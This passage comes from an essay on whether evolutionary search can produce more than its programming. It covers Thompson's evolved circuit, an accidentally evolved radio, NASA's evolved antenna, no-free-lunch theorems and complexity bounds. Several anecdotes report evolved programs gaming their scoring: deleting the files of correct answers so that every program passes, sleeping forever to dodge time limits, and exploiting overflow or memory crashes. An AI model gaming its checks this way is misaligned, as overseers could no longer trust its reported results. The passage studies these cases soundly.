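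Some of these 32 cells had no wired path to the output. Clamping certain ones caused only small faults, such as a short delay. But clamping one in the opposite corner severely impaired the circuit, although that cell's output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

A digital designer would not have planned for either. Designers treat a cell as a logic gate that is either on or off, and follow rules that keep this description accurate. Each cell is actually a group of transistors whose voltages vary continuously. Thompson had imposed none of the usual rules, and he wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer".

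In 1999 Thompson and Paul Layzell published a closer analysis. The circuit's input was a square wave, which alternates between high and low. It stayed high for 500 microseconds (millionths of a second) at a time in the slower tone and 50 in the faster one. Within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, the loops in the circuit settled into a fixed state, and Thompson and Layzell could detect no activity until the input went low again. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low, the output had responded correctly to how long the input had been high, so something had recorded the time while the circuit was apparently inactive.

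The researchers ruled out both stray pulses circulating in the loops and the chip heating itself. Neither a computer simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips worked. They guessed that a small charge was slowly building up or draining away somewhere in the silicon, but could not confirm it.

They had more success with the unconnected cells, which lay next to paths where signal timing was critical. Changing the delays on those paths in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. They also went back through the run to find the first circuit that responded to frequency. Its immediate predecessor did not respond, though an engineer comparing their logic diagrams would have found them identical. The circuits differed only in details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

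This is strong evidence for the third reading of "more than its programming", that the algorithm adds information. Thompson cannot have put the timing mechanism into the fitness function or the encoding, because two years after publishing the circuit he still did not know exactly what the mechanism was.

### What the chip contributed

The 1,800 digits do not contain the mechanism either, because they are switch positions that produce a tone discriminator when loaded onto the right chip. The output therefore went beyond what the designer wrote, and the chip, which was itself an input, supplied the rest.

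The circuit depended on that input less closely than people sometimes claim. It worked perfectly over the 10-degree range that the population had experienced while evolving, although Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the windows on a breezy evening. At each extreme, the output for one of the tones flicked to the wrong voltage for a small fraction of the time. At its usual temperature, the circuit gave a steady 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz, so it had not simply memorised two tones.

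Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect behaviour. On another chip of the same model, the best circuit performed worse than on the original.

Supposedly identical chips can run the same circuit at different speeds. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four modern chips of the same model, and its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%. A clock protects most designs from such variation, but not a circuit that keeps time by the physical quirks of its cells.

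For years almost nobody could try to replicate Thompson's result, because the manufacturer discontinued his type of chip and the industry moved to secret, encrypted formats for the strings that configure these devices. Whitley and colleagues used a newer chip whose format others had reverse-engineered. They restricted its connections and functions by hand, since the search space would otherwise have been far too large, and evolved two circuits simpler than Thompson's. Later, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reported an evolved tone discriminator. Evolution can therefore produce a circuit for this task on other hardware, but that circuit need not use the same physical effect as Thompson's.

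A sceptic can still say that nothing came out that Thompson had not put in, if the silicon counts as something he put in. But this is the same ambiguity that weakened Arthur Samuel's argument about checkers. Thompson supplied the chip without knowing about the property that made the circuit work, although he expected the physics to matter and left out the usual design rules for that reason.

### What Thompson had to know

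The scoring gives the sceptic a better argument. Thompson's earlier experiments failed because he checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 0 from a logical 1. Small improvements did not raise the score, so selection could not favour them. He solved this by measuring the average voltage instead.

Even the new score needed adjustment. A circuit that copies its input has a high output half the time whichever tone is playing, so it ought to score zero, but Thompson's equipment gave slightly different readings for the two tones. When he set the constants k₁ and k₂ to 1, useless copying circuits scored high enough that the population got stuck on them permanently. He measured the discrepancy and chose new constants to cancel it. This correction came entirely from him, and without it the tone circuit would probably not have evolved. He says that devising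 a suitable way to evaluate candidates can be non-trivial.

Thompson's experiment supports only part of Toffoli's camera argument, which holds that nobody can reward the right steps without already knowing them, and so implies that the design came from the designer. Thompson did have to recognise partial success, and he had to close off one dead end. But his score depended only on the voltage at a single pin and rewarded no particular arrangement of cells. He had no idea what a half-finished discriminator would look like inside, and nobody would have planned the actual route, in which neat behaviour was gained at generation 1,100 and lost by generation 1,400. Toffoli is right that the designer has to provide a score that rises with partial success, but wrong if he means that the designer must know the intermediate steps in advance.

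The circuit is weaker evidence for the second reading, that an evolved design can perform better than the designer's own. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would need significantly more silicon for the same task, but he admitted that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". His paper reports no human attempt under the same restrictions.

### The evolved radio

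Layzell had meanwhile built a board of about 1,500 electronic switches that could connect plug-in components in almost any arrangement. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe how he used the board and ten transistors to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. He was aiming for 25 kHz without the capacitors that conventional oscillators use to set their timing.

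Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. In preliminary trials Layzell rewarded only oscillation, and the search had nothing to build on. He therefore gave credit for any strong output, even if it was just noise. The fitness function became:

score = a + k × (f_min/f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz

score = a, otherwise

Here, a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among 20 samples taken over about two milliseconds. The ratio f_min/f_max rewards a steady frequency, the last bracket rewards closeness to the target, and k is a scaling constant. The 60 Hz limit was meant to keep 50 Hz hum from the British mains supply from counting as oscillation.

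Ten of the 20 runs produced a real oscillator within 1% of the target frequency, but these oscillators were hard to explain. When Layzell replaced the transistors in a typical one with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance he expected in the circuit did not oscillate.

Some other circuits scored well, but on an oscilloscope their outputs were weak and their frequencies fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. Layzell had guarded against interference from the mains but not from the computers. The radio signals were apparently steady enough over the short sampling period to earn a good score. The tracks of the printed circuit board served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high resistance that a radio input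 needs. Many of the circuits that failed to oscillate even responded to a hand held nearby.

Other circuits depended on the laboratory in different ways. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, though they worked again once reloaded. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope that measured them as a path to ground and failed without it.

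The radio was clearly an unforeseen result, but it is a poor example of better performance because it did not do what Layzell wanted. Lehman and colleagues adopt a standard definition of creativity, which requires something to be both original and effective. The radio was original, but it was effective only at earning points. It is important because its signal came from radio waves, which nobody had listed among the inputs, and nobody had assigned the transistors to act as a receiver.

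### Could a simulation have produced the radio?

Bird and Layzell think not, and they extend the point to every simulation. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. To simulate a sensor, a programmer must write down how each stimulus changes the sensor's state.
2. The programmer includes only those parts of the environment that seem relevant, because simulating everything would take too much computing.
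3. So the programmer fixes every possible interaction between the simulated creature and its surroundings before the run begins.
4. A new kind of sensor responds to something that the creature's ancestors did not use and that nobody chose from a list in advance.
5. A simulation can therefore adjust and combine sensors, but in practice it cannot produce a new kind.

In *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, Bird, Layzell and colleagues use a classification by the theorist Peter Cariani to compare adaptation in machines to language. Most adaptive machines form new words from a fixed alphabet, but a few can add letters to it, as natural evolution did with colour vision.

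Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had done this. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask put small platinum electrodes in a dish of iron sulphate solution and passed a limited current between them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it was weak. Pask increased the current whenever the dish behaved as he wanted, without specifying what should grow. In about half a day he had trained it to distinguish a 50 Hz sound from a 100 Hz one. Other dishes became sensitive to magnetism or acidity. Bird and Layzell attribute both devices' success to three conditions: they were in the physical world, their parts had no fixed function, and those parts responded to many kinds of stimulus.

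The third step of their argument is true, but programmers often write interactions into software without knowing about them. Lehman and colleagues give several examples. Karl Sims, whose toppling creatures had exploited his measure of speed, also bred simulated swimmers. Some gained free energy by twitching small body parts very fast, because his program accumulated errors when it calculated rapid motion. Babak Hodjat evolved a set of rules for routing signals that seemed too short to work, but it passed when he tested it on every possible case. It relied on the order in which the software happened to evaluate rules, much as Thompson's circuit relied on cells that were not wired to it.

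Some candidates have even exploited the computer they ran on. Researchers using GenProg, the repair system that once "fixed" a sorting program by making it return an empty list, scored programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, which caused the test to give every program a perfect score. When users limited each program's processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses no processor time.

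In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students' programs competed at a version of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by immediately placing a mark an enormous distance away. Its opponents tried to store a board large enough to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. The students had written all the code, but none of them had considered that a move could make an opponent run out of memory.

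These cases refute a strong version of the argument, that a simulation can produce only what its author had in mind, but they don't refute the more careful version. Sims's swimmers could never have evolved to pick up a radio signal, because his program contained no radio waves and gave them no access to anything outside it. Designs evolved in a closed simulation can exploit whatever its author wrote, including the mistakes, but they can't draw on parts of the world that the author left out. Evolution can add the kind of information found in Thompson's circuit only when there is a connection to something outside the program.

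Exploiting a simulator's mistakes is also less useful than exploiting real physics. In another 1997 experiment, Robert Feldt evolved a controller to brake aircraft landing on a ship and soon got nearly perfect scores. The controller was applying so much force that the number overflowed the computer's storage and the simulator recorded it as zero. That force would have damaged a real aircraft. Thompson's circuit, by contrast, worked because the effect it used was real, even though nobody had modelled it.

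Later writers have mostly accepted that the limit exists in practice. Taylor (2003), in *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems*, agreed that organisms in most existing models could not evolve ways of interacting with their environment beyond those the designer had provided, and proposed a model with a less rigid boundary between organism and environment. *Metasensor* (2024) observed that sensor evolution in robotics still often means choosing a combination of sensors from the designer's library. That observation is weaker evidence for the limit than it seems, because many robot builders want reliable parts and have no reason to try to evolve a new sense.

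### An antenna for three satellites

Evolution in simulation interests engineers because it too can go beyond a designer's knowledge, even without outside physics. NASA's Space Technology 5 mission (ST5) is an example. Its three satellites, each about half a metre across, needed small antennas that could transmit evenly over a wide range of angles. The mission's managers had hired a contractor, who produced a conventional helical design, and Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved an alternative.

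Each antenna's genotype was a tree of building instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle", so the algorithm was a form of genetic programming. A program calculated how each antenna would radiate and multiplied three penalties, one for reflecting power back down the feed wire and two for weak signals at the required angles. The antenna with the lowest product ranked best. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the engineers used two algorithms with different encodings and fitness functions, and built the best antenna from each.

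The mission's orbit then changed, and within a month the team had evolved and built a new antenna to meet the new requirements. It looks like a bent paper clip, and Linden and colleagues say expert designers would be unlikely to produce such a shape. On a model of the spacecraft, two of the contractor's antennas achieved 38% efficiency, two evolved antennas achieved 93%, and one of each achieved 80%. The evolved design took about three person-months of work, compared with five for the conventional one. The evolved antenna flew on 22 March 2006 and was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

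The evolved antenna is much better evidence of superior performance than the tone circuit, because there was a human design to compare it with and a customer who needed it to work. It still doesn't show that the algorithm outperformed human antenna design in general. One contractor's helix is not the best that people could have done, and the comparison comes from the team that evolved the antenna. The engineers also made some of the important choices themselves. Past experience led them to choose a simple wire antenna. Their first encoding required four identical arms, which they knew would leave a blind spot directly overhead. The new orbit made that unacceptable, so they changed the encoding to a single arm. They left out branches because branching antennas had proved hard to build accurately. The algorithm could not have switched to a single arm itself, because its search space contained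 only four-armed designs.

The engineers did not know which bends in the wire would work. Their software contained the physics of radio antennas, so in one sense the answer was there from the start, though nobody had seen it. The antenna went beyond its designers' knowledge because the algorithm worked out consequences of physics they already knew, whereas Thompson's circuit did so by using a physical effect that nobody had described.

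A design that scores highly in a simulation can also be useless. Lehman and colleagues report an evolved lens system that performed twice as well as designs previously thought to be optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. In another project, a program evolved ways for a six-legged robot to walk after damage. The researchers sorted the gaits by how often each foot touched the ground, and assumed that no gait could keep all six feet in the air all the time. The algorithm found one, in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The lens was useless because the requirements left out something every expert knew, but the walk met its requirements in a way the experts had thought impossible. Only someone who knows the purpose of the exercise can tell these two kinds of result apart. The engineer Robert Marks goes further and denies that such surprises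 show any creativity in the program.

### Aims and endless novelty

None of these designs had an aim of its own, though some people have been tempted to think an evolved machine might, because such designs are hard to understand. Discover reported that Inman Harvey, who worked with Thompson, thought people would more readily attribute consciousness to an evolved robot because they could not analyse how it worked. Thompson was not persuaded. His own circuit is a good reason for caution, since it was at least as mysterious as anything Harvey had in mind and only told two tones apart. Selection is enough to explain both Ofria's digital organisms and the program that deleted the answer files, although that program's behaviour looks more deliberate than the circuit's.

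The designs aren't evidence of unending novelty either. Thompson left his genetic algorithm running for nearly a thousand generations after the last spikes had disappeared, but the best circuit's behaviour didn't visibly change. Although mutation and crossover continued, the circuit already did everything the score rewarded. At NASA, the algorithm produced a second kind of antenna only after the orbit changed and the engineers rewrote the encoding and the fitness function.

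## Does evolutionary search create information or only use what it was given?

Adrian Thompson had to correct his scoring before a tone circuit could evolve, and NASA's engineers had to change their encoding before they got an antenna for the new orbit. A 1997 theorem explains why such choices matter. William Dembski and Robert Marks later built on it to argue that an evolutionary search never creates information and only uses what its programmer supplied.

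### The no free lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A problem here is a fitness function f that gives each point in a finite search space one value from a finite set. A search algorithm is a rule for choosing the next point to test, given the points already tested and their values. It cannot look inside the function, and only tests of new points count. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any number of tests m, and any list of values d,

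Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a finds the values d, in that order, in its first m tests of f. The sum runs over all possible functions. Any measure of success that depends only on the values found, such as the highest score so far, therefore has the same average for both algorithms.

The mathematician Meester illustrates this with three points, a, b and c, each with the value 0 or 1. Eight functions can assign these values, and the aim is to find a 1 within two tests.

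| Values of a, b, c | Test a and b | Test a and c | Test b and c | Test two at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | fails | fails | fails | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | fails | succeeds | succeeds | 2/3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | succeeds | fails | succeeds | 2/3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | succeeds | succeeds | fails | 2/3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | 1 |
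| 1, 1, 1 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | 1 |
| Average | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Using the first result to choose the second test does not help. If a is 0, four functions remain possible. In two of them b is 1, and in two of them c is 1, so there is no reason to test one before the other. Häggström gives the general reason in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*. Picking a function at random from the full set is equivalent to picking the value at each point independently, so the values already found give no clue to the rest.

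A genetic algorithm relies on high scores as clues that related strings will also score well. Averaged over all possible functions, it does no better than blind search, which tests points in random order. In practice, its average is slightly worse because it retests some strings. Even in the ones-counting example with four strings, two of the offspring were identical.

### What the theorem leaves open

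The theorem doesn't imply that real problems resemble a random draw from all functions. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the average over all functions as a tool for proving other results. He considers a different formula more fundamental:

P(φ | a, m) = Σ_f P(f) × D(f)

Here, φ is a level of performance, P(f) is the probability that f is the problem at hand, and D(f) is the probability that algorithm a performs at level φ on f in m tests. D depends only on the algorithm, and P depends only on the world. An algorithm does well if it is good at the functions that come up, which Wolpert calls being aligned with them.

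Wolpert shows that all algorithms also tie when averaged over every possible P(f), the probability distribution over functions, so knowing only that some functions come up more often than others doesn't favor any algorithm. For someone who wants high scores, an algorithm that always steps downhill beats one that steps uphill on as many functions as it loses, when each win is weighted by its size. Nobody would choose the downhill algorithm, but that preference depends on an assumption about which landscapes exist.

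Later work showed that all algorithms tie on a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling a function's scores among the points always produces another function in the set (McDermott, 2019, *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*). Practical problems generally fail this test. McDermott gives the example of finding the shortest round trip through six cities, where the best route has length 6 and the worst has length 32. No set of distances between the cities could produce the same scores with those two swapped. The theorem therefore does not rule out an algorithm that beats blind search on every route-finding problem, or even on every problem that anyone cares about, though McDermott thinks the second is unlikely.

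McDermott also disagrees with Wolpert and Macready about what an algorithm's user has to know. Wolpert and Macready wrote that a problem's structure "must be known and reflected directly in the choice of algorithm" to justify that choice. McDermott objects that an algorithm performs equally well whatever its user knows, and that many people get good results without being able to describe the structure they are exploiting. Both are right, because users need to know the structure to justify confidence in advance, but they can succeed without knowing it. McDermott adds that general-purpose methods have gone through a kind of selection, since researchers keep and vary the ones that work and abandon the others.

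The theorem also assumes that a candidate's score doesn't depend on the other candidates, which wasn't true in Robert Axelrod's second experiment, where the strategies played against each other. Wolpert and Macready's *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* extends their framework to such cases and shows that some algorithms are then better on average than others. For example, an algorithm wastes tests if it tries its champion only against very weak opponents.

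### Active information

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, proposed a way to measure how much help a search receives. Let Ω be the search space, T the set of acceptable solutions, p the probability that a blind search succeeds, and q the probability that the actual search succeeds. For a single blind try, p = |T|/|Ω|. They define three quantities, all in bits:

- endogenous information, the difficulty of the problem for a blind search: I_Ω = −log₂ p
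- exogenous information, the difficulty that remains for the actual search: I_S = −log₂ q
- active information, the difference: I₊ = I_Ω − I_S = log₂(q/p)

Their first example is a combination lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. Someone who tries eight of the 100,000 combinations has a probability of 0.00008 of opening it, so the endogenous information is 13.6 bits. If all the digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain. Someone who knows this has a probability of 0.00256 of opening it in eight tries, so the exogenous information is 8.6 bits. The hint therefore provides 5 bits of active information. A false hint can provide negative active information, because it directs the search to the wrong combinations.

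They then discuss "Weasel", a program that the biologist Richard Dawkins described in his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker* to show how selection differs from pure chance. It starts with 28 random characters and copies them repeatedly with occasional errors. It keeps the copy that best matches METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL and repeats the process from that copy.

1. Each character is one of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰.
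2. Only one string is correct. The endogenous information is 28 × log₂ 27, or about 133 bits.
3. One version of the program needs about 728 tries, according to Felsenstein, in *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else*. The logarithm of 728 is about 9.5 bits.
4. The active information is the difference, about 124 bits.

Dembski and Marks analysed a version that locks correct letters in place and replaces only the others. Their formula gives it about a 52% chance of finishing within 100 tries, which makes its active information about 126 bits. Dawkins's program let correct letters mutate again, but a copy that lost one was less likely to be the best match. Locking also requires knowing whether each of the 28 letters is correct, whereas Dawkins's program needed only the number of correct letters. Even so, the two versions have nearly the same active information.

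The same reasoning applies when the score is the number of ones in a string. Suppose a program starts with 100 zeros, flips one random digit at a time, and keeps the change only if it raises the score. By Dembski and Marks's formula, it reaches 100 ones after about 519 flips on average. The search removes the problem's 100 bits of difficulty at an average of about 0.19 bits per flip, because each score shows whether the last flip helped.

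Dembski and Marks concluded that it is inappropriate to call evolutionary algorithms "creators of novel information". They wrote that the information comes from the programmer, who decides how knowledge about the problem enters the search. They also asked researchers who simulate evolution to report how difficult their problem is and how much active information their program contains. They are clearly right about Weasel, because Dawkins put the target phrase in the fitness function.

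They made this argument in support of intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of design by an intelligent agent. Their paper doesn't mention the view, but Felsenstein quotes a blog post in which Dembski said they were "making an argument that supports ID". Dembski had already used the no free lunch theorem against Darwin in a 2002 book. As Häggström summarises the argument, a blind search through the roughly 10^1,800,000,000 DNA sequences up to the length of the human genome could never find a complex animal. The argument also holds that, by the theorem, evolution should do no better unless its procedure or its landscape already contained the necessary information. Wolpert dismissed Dembski's use of his theorem as "written in jello", according to The Panda's Thumb's *Icons of ID* (2004).

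### How rare are favourable problems?

A stronger version of the sceptical argument drops the average and asks how many problems can suit any one algorithm. Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, defines a problem as a target of a given size paired with an information resource, such as a fitness function, which may or may not point towards the target. Let p be the probability that one blind try hits the target. Then the share of problems on which an algorithm averages a success rate of at least q_min per try is no more than

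p / q_min

Averaged over all possible problems, every algorithm has a success rate of p, the fraction of the search space that the target fills. This limits how many problems an algorithm can do well on, because too many would raise its average above p. If the target fills a millionth of the space, an algorithm can succeed on at least half its tries for at most two problems in a million. In terms of active information, an algorithm can gain b bits or more on at most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of problems. An advantage of 124 bits is therefore possible on fewer than one problem in 10³⁷.

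Montañez presents this as an answer to critics who say that real problems are not all equally likely. He replies that favourable problems are a tiny share of the possible ones, whatever the real distribution. That is true, but they can still make up most of the problems that occur. Meaningful sentences, for example, are a tiny share of all strings of letters, yet they are most of what people type. Montañez in effect accepts this, since he says that an algorithm can expect a net gain only if the real distribution favours problems that suit it. He also makes the fair point that a good match between algorithm and problem calls for an explanation.

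His work also shows what the explanation has to provide. He proves that the expected success rate per try, q, satisfies

q ≤ (I(T; F) + D + 1) / I_Ω

I(T; F) is how many bits of information the resource F provides about the target T. D measures how predictable the target is in advance, and I_Ω is the difficulty of the problem. If F provides no information about the target and every target is equally likely, q cannot exceed 1/I_Ω. For a problem as hard as Weasel, this limit is 1/133, which is far above the actual chance of hitting the target blindly. A high success rate on a hard problem therefore requires that the scores be related to the target or that the target be predictable in some other way, but nobody has to know the target. As Montañez observes, the scores are often related to the target automatically, because people usually define the target as whatever scores above some threshold.

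### Why real landscapes are smooth

Häggström also explains why the theorem does not apply to biology. In a fitness landscape chosen at random from all possible ones, the fitness of each DNA sequence would be independent of the fitness of similar sequences, so changing one letter would be as disastrous as replacing the whole genome with random letters. Real organisms routinely survive single mutations, so their landscapes are nothing like this.

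A defender of intelligent design can accept this and ask who made the landscape smooth. Felsenstein, an evolutionary biologist, answers that the smoothness may need no special maker. When he moves a pebble in his back yard, a few blades of grass shift, but the trees and fences stay where they are. Most things in the physical world interact weakly or not at all, so small changes usually have small effects, and he suggests that this may be why landscapes are smooth. If so, Dembski and Marks's argument becomes a question about where the laws of physics come from. Felsenstein adds that a designer who had made the landscapes smooth would still be relying on natural selection, which would at most support the belief that God works through evolution.

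Felsenstein and English developed this reply in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, which answers a later paper by Dembski, Winston Ewert and Marks. That paper counts almost any process that ends in a result as a search, including processes that move toward lower fitness or ignore fitness, and shows that searches much better than chance are rare. Felsenstein and English point out that anything resembling evolution already belongs to a small minority of these searches, because it responds to fitness. Their example is a "greedy" climber that starts at a random DNA sequence of 1,000 letters, looks at all 3,000 sequences that differ by one letter, and moves to the fittest of them if it is fitter than the starting sequence. After one step, its chance of having reached the fittest possible sequence is about 3,001 times the chance of hitting it with a single random draw. This holds on any landscape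 without ties, even one where fitness values are assigned at random.

The climber in this example examined 3,001 sequences, and a blind search that examined as many would improve its chances by the same factor, so the example does not show that climbing is better than guessing. English also ran simulations in which the climber kept going on a noise landscape until no neighbour was fitter. It typically stopped at a sequence fitter than 99.98% of all sequences, but the best of about 5,000 random draws would usually do as well. These results still show that a search can have active information without a designer, because it can get that information by examining many candidates. By Dembski and Marks's own formula, a blind search that makes Q tries has about log₂ Q bits of active information.

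Smooth landscapes make climbing more effective than blind search. On the most favourable landscape, where every sequence has a neighbour that leads towards the best one, 49 steps can reach the top from about 1.2 × 10¹⁰⁷ starting points. The climber examines at most about 147,000 sequences. Testing that many at random would improve the chance of finding the best sequence only 147,000-fold over a single guess. Felsenstein and English attribute smooth landscapes to ordinary physics and leave the origin of physical laws to cosmologists. They also reject the idea that evolution has a single target. A species can do well without reaching the fittest possible sequence, so a calculation like the one for Weasel, which accepts only one string, exaggerates the difficulty.

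McDermott gives another reason to expect helpful landscapes, based on the anthropic principle, the idea that observers can find themselves only in a universe that allows them to exist. Creatures that evolved must live in a world regular enough for evolution to work, and engineers' problems come from that same world. This gives reason to expect that problems generally have structure, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular program can use that structure.

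In software, the smoothness of a fitness landscape depends partly on the designer. McDermott notes that someone could make even the ones-counting problem hard by redefining which strings count as neighbours. Human choices also caused John Holland's trouble with breeding FORTRAN text and Thompson's trouble with his first scoring rule. Physics does not correct such choices, so Dembski and Marks are right that programmers often contribute to the structure a search exploits.

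Dembski and Marks's measure, active information, does not show how much programmers contribute, though, partly because it depends on the baseline. If the blind typist in the Weasel calculation types each letter as often as it appears in English, the difficulty of finding an average English phrase as long as the Weasel target falls by about 20 bits. The active information of any program that finds the phrase falls by the same amount, even though the program has not changed. Dembski and Marks acknowledge that other baselines are possible. The right baseline is much less obvious for a DNA sequence or a circuit.

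### Does the designer have to know the answer?

A search that reliably beats blind testing on a hard problem must have some structure to exploit. The no free lunch theorem and Montañez's bounds establish this, and the critics of intelligent design accept it. It constrains anyone who hopes for a program that can solve every possible problem. But Dembski and Marks go further when they credit the information to the programmer. The formula for active information contains only p and q, the chances of success without help and with it, so it can't be used to identify who or what provided the help.

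In most searches, the help given to the program is different from the answer. Anyone can write down the conditions of Alan Turing's puzzle about the sum of a number's digits without knowing that the answer is 81. Similarly, Thompson could write a scoring rule for his circuit without knowing how the silicon would keep time. This difference is easy to overlook in Weasel, where the help and the answer are the same.

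Meester rejects intelligent design but comes closer to Dembski and Marks on this point. He argues that an efficient program must have been carefully chosen to suit its fitness function, and calls such simulations "intrinsically teleological", or directed towards a goal from the start. His simplest example is a search for the word YES in which the scores show exactly which letters are correct, and he extends the point to Avida, a simulated world of digital organisms. He is right that the programmer chooses the goal and often adjusts the program to reach it, which is a good reason to be cautious about treating a simulation as proof of what nature can do. But this does not mean the programmer foresaw the solution, and Meester himself mentions that some of Avida's solutions surprised the researchers.

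Nobody can calculate the active information for Thompson's circuit. His run made roughly 200,000 tests, and a blind search of that length would have less than 18 bits of active information. But p is unknown, because nobody knows how many of the possible strings would make a working tone detector. Dembski and Marks ask researchers to report these figures, which is reasonable for a puzzle with one known answer but often impossible in the cases where people most want to know what evolution contributed.

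Felsenstein says that, on Dembski and Marks's account, natural selection transfers information from the landscape into the genotype. Someone can accept this and still hold that an evolved design contains knowledge its designer lacked, because the landscape may reflect facts the designer never learned. Thompson's chip supplied such facts. NASA's antenna is a harder case, because the engineers had already written the relevant physics into their simulator. Whether working out the consequences of that physics adds information depends on the definition of information. Measured by Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs an object), it adds almost none, because the simulator, the search program and the random seed were already enough to produce the antenna.

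## Do theorems about computation limit what a fixed program can produce?

Like NASA's antenna program, any deterministic program that runs without outside input adds almost no Kolmogorov complexity to what it started with. This follows from a simple inequality, which is an exact form of Arthur Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in.

### The bound on complexity

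Take a system with a starting state M₀ and a rule S that turns each state into the next, and let M_t be its state after t steps. K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x in bits. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, give the bound as

K(M_t) ≤ K(S) + K(M₀) + K(t) + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on t. The proof is short.

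1. Write down the shortest descriptions of S, M₀ and t, in a code that marks where each one ends.
2. Add an instruction to start from M₀, apply S t times and output the result. The length of this instruction is c.
3. Together these make a program that outputs M_t.
4. K(M_t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs M_t, so it cannot exceed the length of this one.

Suppose the rule and the starting state together take 10,000 bits, and the system runs for 2^40 steps, or about a trillion. In binary, 2^40 has 41 digits. To mark where the number ends, the code puts its length in front (41, which takes six binary digits), and in front of that six ones and a zero to show how long the length is. The number of steps therefore takes 54 bits to encode. The final state has a complexity of at most 10,054 bits plus c, however large it is. Doubling the running time adds only about one bit to the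 limit, and raising the limit to 20,000 bits would take roughly 2^10,000 steps.

In a genetic algorithm, M_t is the population after t steps, and M₀ includes the random seed. Picking out the best string takes only one more short instruction, so an evolved design can be no more complex than the program, the seed and the number of steps combined, plus a constant. The choice of programming language also changes K by no more than a constant.

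Nobody can calculate K exactly in general. A compression program gives an upper limit, but there is no general way to tell how far that limit is above the true value (Abrahão and Zenil, 2021, *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers*). This doesn't weaken the bound, which is itself only an upper limit.

### What random input adds

If a program reads r bits from outside, its description has to include them, and the limit rises by about r bits. Adrian Thompson's tone circuit was not held to the original limit because the scores brought measurements of a real chip into the run. Alan Turing applied the same reasoning when he remarked that a pupil cannot receive more bits than the number of rewards and punishments given.

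Truly random input can raise the limit a great deal, because a series of coin tosses almost never has a short description. The chance that a string of tosses can be compressed by c bits or more is less than 2⁻ᶜ, so fewer than one string in 1,000 can be shortened by ten bits. If a 10,000-bit program stores a million tosses, its final state will almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, a hundred times the length of the program.

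By this measure the program has far exceeded its programming, but it has produced only noise. Sophistication, a measure Koppel proposed in 1988, separates structure from noise. It splits a near-shortest description of an object into a program that captures the object's pattern and data that fill in the rest. The object's sophistication is the length of the program alone. A million zeros have low sophistication because a tiny program prints them. A million coin tosses also have low sophistication, because the program only has to copy the data.

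A genetic algorithm that took its mutations from a true random source could likewise end with a genotype that no program could compress. The random bits would explain why the genotype was complex, but not why it worked. Which mutations survived would still depend on the fitness function and the conditions under which the program tested the candidates.

### The program that lists every string

The bound allows a fixed program's output to become arbitrarily complex, because K(t) has no maximum. A program that prints every string of zeros and ones in order (0, 1, 00, 01 and so on) is only a few lines long, but given enough time it prints every circuit design, proof and novel, without distinguishing them from gibberish. This is consistent with the bound because a particular string of 1,000 digits appears after roughly 2^1,000 steps, so stating when it appears usually takes about as many bits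 as stating the string itself.

A simple definition of open-ended evolution requires only that every state of the system eventually be followed by a more complex one. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues point out that the string-lister meets this definition. If complexity is measured as Kolmogorov complexity, so does any deterministic program that produces infinitely many different states, including one that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on forever.

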